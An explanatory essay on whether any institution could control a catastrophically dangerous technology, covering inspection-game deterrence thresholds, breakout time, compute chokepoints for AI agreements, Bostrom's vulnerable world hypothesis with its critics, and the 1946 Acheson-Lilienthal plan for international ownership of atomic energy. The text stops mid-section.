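# Whether Any Institution Could Control a Dangerously Powerful Technology

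## The question, and why oversight of a dangerous technology may be missing

Some technologies can cause destruction that no state could repair. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, some biological weapons may qualify, and a growing number of researchers expect that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will. Arms control researchers have long asked whether any institution could control such a technology, and researchers who study regulation have taken up the question more recently. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious mathematical work on the question to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of weapons inspection.

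Oversight is missing when no body has both the authority and the means to check those who develop or hold a dangerous technology. An international agency with a mandate but no inspectors lacks the means, and an intelligence service that can photograph a foreign weapons plant but cannot order anyone to close it lacks the authority.

### What a controlling institution has to do

Scholars of regulation took their definition of control from cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems such as thermostats. *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (Black, 2002) presents control as the ability to keep a system within some preferred subset of its possible states, which requires setting standards, gathering information and modifying behavior. If any of these is missing, there is no control in the cybernetic sense. A thermostat has a dial, a thermometer and a boiler switch. Similarly, an arms treaty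 needs a rule and ways to detect violations and enforce it.

The fourth requirement is that oversight adapt as the technology changes. A rule that covers one way of making a weapon stops being effective once engineers find a cheaper way. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, include assessing whether current tools work, and modifying them when they do not, among the tasks of enforcement.

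Failure in one function tends to weaken the others. Baldwin and Black give the example of English sea fisheries, where boats move around, there are many landing places, and inspectors reach only a small share of the boats and landing places. Auditors concluded that the number of undetected infringements was "impossible to determine". A regulator in that position can hardly tell whether its penalties are too weak, so it has little basis for changing them.

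Many regulators begin with persuasion, then escalate to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a license. Baldwin and Black observe that this gradual escalation may not be feasible when the risk is potentially catastrophic, and that the regulator may have to take severe measures at once. An institution would therefore need its strongest powers from the start, but states are least likely to hand over those powers.

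### Why nobody may be in charge

Restraint is a collective action problem because everyone would be better off if all held back, but each party does better still by going ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this to two rival powers considering a pause in developing the most capable AI. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and its rival gets 3.2. Each country does better by advancing whatever the other does (3.2 against 2.5, or 1.0 against 0.6), so without a verifiable agreement both race and end with 1.0. The figures are illustrative, and only their order matters for the argument.

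Regulators also know less than the people they regulate. Black describes two versions of this problem. In the familiar version, a government cannot know as much about an industry as the industry does. In the more radical one, no single actor has all the knowledge that the problem requires, so a regulator could demand every file and still not understand the risk. The familiar version clearly applies to AI. Developers often keep key information proprietary, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the expert assessment by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026).

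Borders also limit oversight. A national regulator cannot give orders abroad, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states participate continuously in the main international collaborations on AI. Even states that join a treaty may not help enforce it, because a given violation threatens some of them more than others. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, notes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, while East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq.

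*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals may refuse inspections because the same inspection that proves compliance may also reveal how to attack the inspected state. On this account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which rivals could count through espionage. If Coe and Vaynman are right, more goodwill or a better-funded inspectorate would often not have been enough, because for some weapons any inspection revealing enough to satisfy one side would be too dangerous for the other.

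Those who profit from a technology have reasons to resist rules, and they usually have more at stake per person than the public that would benefit from restraint. Black's list of ways regulation fails includes regulated parties with little inclination to comply and regulators with little motive to act in the public interest, a failure scholars call capture.

This resistance grows with time, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a society can change a technology but knows too little about its harmful effects to choose the changes well, and by the time it knows what to change, the technology is too entrenched. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and adjust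 their lives around it, and by then some groups have an interest in keeping it.

A common response to the dilemma is to call for earlier, "upstream" regulation. A skeptical essay, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), objects that such calls merely restate the dilemma. The objection is fair as far as it goes, because wanting to act early does not supply the missing knowledge. Collingridge himself advised societies to put less effort into prediction and more into keeping their decisions reversible, so that they could still correct a technology after learning what it does. This advice seems to have spread less widely than the dilemma itself. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma more often than they engage deeply with the work behind it.

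The dilemma is less severe for weapons than for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and destructive uses. The designers of a bomb know what it is for, so early ignorance is mostly about how soon it will work and how easily others could copy it. With dual-use technology, the harmful use may stay hidden among the useful ones, and the useful ones create constituencies for the technology. Roberts points out that civilian industry leaves states with substantial latent chemical and biological capabilities, which they could turn to weapons if they chose to break a treaty.

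### How good inspection must be

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It is seldom complete, because inspectors have limited time and money, so the practical question is how much is enough.

Suppose that a party to an agreement gains G if it cheats unseen and loses L if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability p. Set the value of compliance at zero. Cheating is then worth, on average, (1 − p)G − pL. A party that cares only about this average will comply when it is below zero, and rearranging gives the condition

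p > G / (G + L).

Avenhaus derives the same threshold, in different notation, for a state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention. With a prize of G = 10 and a penalty of L = 5, the probability of detection must exceed 10/15, or about 0.67. If the prize rises to 95 and the penalty stays at 5, it must exceed 0.95. A more decisive technology offers a larger prize, so it requires better inspection. Heavier penalties can compensate, but they have to grow in proportion to the prize. With a prize of 95, the penalty must rise to 47.5 to bring the requirement back down to 0.67. Avenhaus also models ticket checks on public transport, where the requirement is much easier to meet. If the fine for riding without a ticket is twenty times the fare, checking one passenger in twenty makes the expected fine equal to the fare.

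States are harder to fine, and many schemes look weakest in the size of L. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it also fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. He distinguished measures that restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement from measures that also punish the violator. As Roberts recounts, Iklé thought restoration a poor deterrent, because the cheater's view of it is "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, restoration alone means L = 0. The threshold is then 1, so imperfect inspection does not deter violations.

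Gan's example is more hopeful because the cheater values the agreement. A country that gets caught falls from 2.5 to the 1.0 of an open race, a loss of 1.5, while successful cheating would gain it only 0.7. The threshold for the chance of detection is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Restoration can therefore deter cheating, provided both sides much prefer mutual restraint to a race.

The victim must also be willing to respond. In Gan's model, it resumes development only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and the added risk of catastrophe. If a technology is so dangerous that a government believes a race would probably end in disaster, that government has good reason to stay out even after its rival cheats, and a rival that understands this has less to fear from being caught.

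A low threshold should not be very reassuring. If the chance of detection is 32 percent, an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so safety depends entirely on nobody trying. With a weapon of mass destruction, that leaves little protection against a leader who misjudges the odds or values the prize more than outsiders suppose. A cheater will also choose the route that inspectors watch least. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a regime's overall chance of detection is therefore roughly that of its weakest part. Inspectors who cover two routes at 99 percent and a third at 50 percent have about a 50 percent chance of catching a cheater.

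More sensitive inspections also produce more false alarms. Avenhaus shows that if inspectors sometimes accuse an innocent state, and this harms both sides, steady compliance is no longer a stable outcome when the inspector can choose not to inspect. If the state always complied, the inspector would choose not to inspect, and the state could then cheat. The model's remedy is for the inspector to always inspect and to credibly announce in advance how many false alarms it will accept.

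### The time condition

Detection that comes too late is worthless. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, take the aim of inspection from the wording of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which speaks of deterrence "by the risk of early detection". How early depends on the breakout time: the time a party would need, after deciding to break an agreement, to obtain the forbidden capability. The condition is

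time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

If breakout takes twelve months and inspectors need five to notice, the other parties have less than seven months to agree on a response and carry it out. The p in the deterrence formula is therefore the probability of detecting a breakout in time to respond, which combines the two conditions into one.

Breakout time can also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. In Gan's model of an AI pause, computing power keeps growing even though nobody uses it to train stronger systems. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a violation is fast enough at the beginning but too slow a year later. Monitoring has to intensify to keep pace, and after about 19 months in the example, it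 costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. These dates depend on assumed values and are not forecasts, but they show why the ability to adapt belongs among the basic functions.

A chokepoint, a scarce input such as enriched uranium or advanced chips through which a technology can be controlled, makes both conditions easier to meet. Inspectors have fewer places to watch, and a cheater needs longer to obtain what it lacks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) states a demanding form of this principle for AI, that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. This requires preventing uncontrolled acquisition, finding capacity already outside the regime, and stopping any from leaving it. If better methods reduce the computing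 power that a dangerous system requires, more actors can build one. Once the requirement falls to a certain level, which the paper calls the enforcement breaking point, a given policy stops working.

### Three broad answers

Views on the problem tend toward one of three positions. Some people, most famously the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hold that a sufficiently destructive and accessible technology would require far stronger policing and a far stronger world authority than any that now exists. Others think limited regimes can suffice if they rest on a chokepoint. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would write safety standards for advanced AI, inspect compliance and share the benefits of research, much as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that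 such proposals depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. A third group thinks either that control is unattainable, because states will refuse the necessary inspection or technology will outrun the rules, or that an authority strong enough to impose control would be worse than the danger. Each position could be right about different technologies. Much depends on who can build the technology, whether it needs a scarce input, whether outsiders can see a violation, who could punish one, and how many years pass between the first warning and a rule that works.

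## A thought experiment: if nuclear bombs had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) begins his case for stronger policing and a stronger world authority by asking what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. On September 12, 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce.

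### How each control fails

Szilard first tries secrecy, asking other physicists not to publish work that points toward the discovery. Few will listen unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. The real Szilard did persuade some colleagues to hold back papers on fission, but others refused. In the story, even complete silence among his friends would only delay others from making the discovery, because physics would advance until any inventive student could make it.

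Szilard then wins over Albert Einstein, and together they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without giving away the secret, so it has to defend an extreme measure in court and in Congress without its best argument. If it succeeds, universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists wonder what the government is hiding. Some of them work it out, and the secret gets out if even one of them publishes it. If 300 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

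Someone who publishes the discovery may mean well. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. Physicists in other countries would also make the discovery independently, and an American ban would not bind them.

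The remaining option is to control the materials. After the first few cities had burned, the public would probably support confiscation, but no society could give up metal. The government could ban glassmaking and seize batteries, but broken glass would still lie everywhere and some people would hide their batteries. Enforcement would require paid informers, police raids on homes, continuous monitoring and perhaps execution on the spot. People would abandon the cities. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble one, but the knowledge survives, so whatever society comes next faces the same threat.

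The thought experiment removes everything that makes real nuclear weapons controllable. Almost anyone could build the bomb, it would need no scarce input, the preparations would look like household repairs, and no authority could reach every household. In reality, only nine states have nuclear weapons, even though the great powers failed to agree on international control after the war. Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit, but he also thinks the world was lucky that the material is hard to make. Energy was never the obstacle. The scientist Michael Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, and he concludes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that there was no obvious reason in advance why the bomb had to be as expensive as it was.

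### What the hypothesis states

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A ball cannot be put back once it is drawn. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's formal version states that if technological development continues, "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" that makes "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

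Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. With about 8.3 billion people alive, 15 percent is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold well short of extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thought repeated regional destruction might be bad enough.

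The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

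The hypothesis is conditional, so it does not imply that civilization is doomed. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

A technology can devastate civilization without being easy to use, and Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which it might happen.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would stabilize it |
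|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing in every state, and global governance where a state refuses to provide it |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something enormously destructive | "Safe first strike" | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up | "Worse global warming" | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
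| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and well-coordinated people go ahead because they think it is safe | "Surprising strangelets" | Neither reliably; better risk assessment may help |

The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to make and still count as Type 1. If a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilization, and Bostrom expects some group would succeed within a few years.

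By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because submarines were so hard to find. In the "safe first strike" version of the Cold War, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might survive almost unharmed, so each would have reason to attack simply because it feared the other.

In the "worse global warming" scenario, the planet warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory could cause this, but each would have a reason to keep emitting.

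The last example concerns a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Analysts put the chance of this at practically zero, but they are sometimes wrong. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. A decade earlier, their colleagues had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom adds that if they had found a 1 percent risk, the United States might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb, and that the disaster would then have been Type 2a because rivalry would have caused it.

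### Why the milder remedies are partial

Stopping all technological development would require invention to end almost everywhere, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. He has more hope for differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defenses arrive before the threats or soon after. A physicist following this principle would avoid working on laser isotope separation, which could let states enrich uranium in smaller plants, and might instead work on detecting secret weapons programs.

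Scientists often reply that somebody else will make the dangerous discovery anyway. Bostrom answers that their work would be wasted effort if it had no effect on the date of the discovery, and that even a month's delay can matter if the technology adds risk every month until a defense exists. Still, the Collingridge dilemma makes it hard to identify dangerous research early. Delay also offers no lasting protection if attack keeps its advantage over defense no matter how far technology advances.

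Changing people's motives would help most where few actors matter. If two nuclear powers trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do, the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming. Changing motives does little when mass destruction is easy. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause such destruction if they could, would reduce that risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a future technology, and the number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the pool of attackers prevents disaster only if the required number falls between half the pool and the whole of it. A factor of two covers about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans four orders, the chance is 0.3/4, or 7.5 percent.

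Restricting materials works when they are rare or when few people can use them. A new biological technique may at first require specialists in a particular kind of laboratory, and screening those specialists could delay misuse by several years. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that customers would not own the machines. Such controls come too late if the ingredients are already widely available when someone discovers how to misuse them. The threshold for treaty inspections was set on the assumption that cheaters mind getting caught. Deterrence fails against members of the apocalyptic residual because they do not mind enough.

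### Two governance gaps

Bostrom finds these remedies partial and concludes that a general solution has to close two gaps. States lack the capacity for preventive policing, which would stop individuals and small groups before they act, and the world lacks effective global governance, which would make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to.

The policing would have to be very reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them destroyed part of a city and killed 150,000 people, they would kill 1.2 billion in total, roughly the threshold for devastation. Police who stopped 99 percent of them would still let through 80 attacks.

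Police would have to be far more reliable if a single success could kill billions. If they had a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each of 8,000 independent attempts, there would still be about a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeded. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, they could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. Bostrom gives no data for the one-in-a-million figure, and many such people would lack the skill or patience to carry out a plan. But even if only 80 of the 8,000 were competent, police could miss no more than about one attempt in 8,000 to keep the chance at 1 percent.

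This is why Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to the cloud. AI classifies what each person is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose. The design includes privacy protections, such as automatic blurring and checks on the officers.

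False alarms would be a serious problem because plotters are so rare. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for each of the 8,000 real plotters. Bostrom expects that after the loss of several cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter, or 800,000 in total.

Policing cannot solve problems between states. A government that controls everything within its borders may still launch a first strike, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A world authority could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect them as intrusively as necessary. It might also keep an arsenal to deter cheating. If individuals could easily cause mass destruction, the authority would have to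 compel every state to monitor its citizens, including states whose constitutions protect privacy, since one state that refused could endanger everyone. Under the hypothesis, the authority could be a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency, and it need not be democratic or even multilateral.

### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom says that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. Whether this is true depends on the year and on how GDP is measured. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives world GDP both at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

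| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World population (approximate) | 7.7 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Cost at $140 per person | $1.08 trillion | $1.16 trillion |
| World GDP at market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | $126.3 trillion |
| Cost as a share | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| World GDP at purchasing power parity | $140.6 trillion | $222.8 trillion |
| Cost as a share | 0.8% | 0.5% |

When the paper appeared, the claim held only at purchasing power parity. At market exchange rates, the price would have had to be about $115. As of 2026, the claim holds on both measures, mainly because nominal GDP has grown.

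The $140 figure is the weaker part of the claim, because Bostrom offers it as a hypothetical price, not an estimate. World output per person is about $15,200 at market exchange rates. If a freedom officer earned that much, spending the entire $140 per person on officers would pay for one per 109 people, with nothing left for devices, data or police. Round-the-clock shifts would leave even fewer on duty at any time, so software would have to do almost all the watching. Bostrom expects savings on crime to offset the cost, but those savings also depend on how well the software works.

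### Acting before the danger is visible

Bostrom doubts that there would be enough time to act if governments waited for a specific danger to appear. Throughout the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and build the institutions to carry it out. By the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom acknowledges, however, that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion.

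A black ball might leave much less time. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper and a blogger soon explains how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. The world might then have hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system would take many years to build. The time to respond could even be negative if people deny the danger, or if those who understand it cannot explain it without spreading the recipe. In the easy nukes story, nobody puts a working rule in place in time.

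For these reasons Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if its builders never intend to turn the key. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use, and showing officials only the information they legitimately need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but a panicked government could also take over the careful project.

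### Whether the danger is growing

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in November 2018. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) observes that many people in the technology industry believe small groups can do more and more damage with germs, bombs or hacking, but he had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can kill no more people than one person could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

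This is good evidence against the claim that the world is already becoming steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which requires only one discovery that breaks the pattern. Experience with earlier explosives gave little warning of nuclear ones. Nielsen recounts that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

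Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown, and the inhabitants would think it impossible until they understood the chemistry. But a little oxygen and one intense spark might burn the planet's surface, because hot magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it.

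The same feature makes the hypothesis hard to test. Nielsen points out that it concerns all possible future technologies, so no run of safe inventions can refute it. He contrasts it with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. He takes vulnerability seriously because fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons all surprised people. Hanson is more cautious because evidence is lacking. He warns that policy built on extreme and unlikely scenarios may go wrong, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, especially since people can invent equally extreme scenarios in which too much government causes the disaster.

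### Whether defense can keep up

Some defenders of rapid progress argue that danger is a reason to invent faster. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could make an engineered pathogen survivable without any surveillance. If a defense can be invented against every catastrophic technology, developing more technologies at once raises the chance that the defense arrives in time, and developing them faster shortens the wait when it does not.

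The first of these effects is real but may be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and civilization survives only if the antidote comes out before or with the black ball. If people draw one ball at a time, the chance of survival is 50 percent. If they draw ten at a time, the two balls have a 9/99 chance of coming out together, which raises the chance of survival to about 54.5 percent. Faster progress helps more when civilization can hold out for a while after the black ball appears. Both cases assume that the antidote exists and that people can use it quickly, but a vaccine, for example, has to be manufactured and distributed first.

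Nielsen notes that safety is partly a public good, which markets undersupply because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. He suggests taxing technologies that endanger others. Without intervention, markets would probably not produce defenses as fast as threats. But governments that try to slow dangerous research may mostly slow the people who obey them. A ban on laser enrichment, for example, would stop power companies sooner than a state that wanted a bomb.

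In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor. He argues that inventions depend on one another in ways researchers can study, and proposes a map of possible technologies that would show where the black balls lie. He compares this to a mechanic's knowledge of a car, but a mechanic has seen thousands of broken cars and nobody has seen a black ball. Malicious people could also use a good map to find black balls, which is the same problem Szilard faced with his colleagues.

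### The danger of the remedy

A world authority able to prevent every catastrophe could also cause one. Governments have committed many of history's largest massacres against their own people. An authority with permanent surveillance and no foreign rivals could do the same with little risk of revolt or invasion. It would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it a motive to suppress dissent and block inventions that might weaken it. It would also have reason to develop dangerous weapons for itself.

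Bostrom recognizes much of this. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end for good, since the regime could forbid any experiment that might reveal a better system. But he does not weigh this danger against the one he describes. He says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of surveillance and world government because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether either would be desirable overall. He claims only to have found one reason in their favor, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Hanson objects that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should look for new harms as well.

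Weighing the risk the system would remove against the risk it would add could change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the hypothesis has a 10 percent chance of being true and the system would prevent half of the resulting disasters. The system would then remove about 5 percentage points of risk, and would be worth building only if it added less than 5 points of risk of something equally bad. Permanent world dictatorship would arguably be worse than devastation as Bostrom defines it, because a civilization that lost 15 percent of its people could still recover.

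Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalizes some of its victims, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, but if heavy surveillance doubled the apocalyptic residual, the police would have to halve the share of attackers they miss to keep the number of successful attacks the same.

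Other critics ask who would decide what counts as a threat. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a security policy centered on the survival of humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, reply that such a policy could let a global security elite pursue its own interests in humanity's name. They call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic sign of where uncritical security thinking can lead. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, also rejects worldwide real-time surveillance, at least for now. Even a well-run system could discourage unusual ideas, and people who trusted it too much might neglect other defenses.

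Nielsen shares these worries but thinks surveillance could be designed much better. He points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, and that companies like Apple have done less harm with such knowledge than he would have predicted in 2000. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while strongly guaranteeing liberty and privacy. He expects large improvements are possible because past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, though he does not yet have a design.

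Bostrom's practical advice is more modest than his panopticon. He recommends starting where black balls seem most likely, by tracking key biological materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, requiring suppliers to know their customers, and strengthening the ban on biological weapons. He cautions that these measures would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

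## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 American officials proposed that an international authority take control of the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. They offered to give up American nuclear weapons once the authority was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode for lessons about later technologies. They call it a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

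### Warnings before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he called for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing weapons and plants. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

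In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant sent a more definite warning to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. They wanted countries to share basic science, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and accept inspections by an international organization. Their forecast was close, as the first Soviet test, in August 1949, came four years and one month after the first American one.

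Officials did little about these warnings until the bombing of Hiroshima made the weapon public, partly because few people knew about it and partly because they were busy with the war. In November 1945 Bush proposed the first detailed scheme. Countries would exchange scientific information, then admit inspectors, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. A version of the scheme went to Moscow in December, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

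### Why inspection alone would fail

The State Department still needed a policy to present there. A committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, did most of the drafting. The consultants finished in under eight weeks, and the State Department published their work in March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

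The board's five members began with the scheme most people had in mind, and all of them rejected it. Under that scheme, states would promise not to build bombs, keep developing atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and let inspectors check. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, transcribed by Atomic Archive, explains that peaceful and military work are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Both begin with the same uranium, and a reactor that makes power can also make plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a plant's owners intended, and the owners could change their minds after the inspectors left.

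Inspection also posed serious practical difficulties. The board cited an estimate that guarding against theft at a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would take 300 people. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, technicians and probably students. The board doubted that able people would take such a dreary job. Those who did would fall behind the engineers they were watching, and they could not look for a device if they had never heard of the principle behind it.

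The board gave most weight to rivalry. If every country ran its own reactors, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a strong reason to start a secret program. A treaty that relied on inspection would therefore cause some of the violations it was meant to catch. The board still considered inspection vital, but wanted to make the inspectors' job much easier.

### Ownership as a warning signal

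The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would own and operate everything dangerous. In Atomic Archive's text, an activity is dangerous if it helps to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. This definition covered uranium mining and refining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives.

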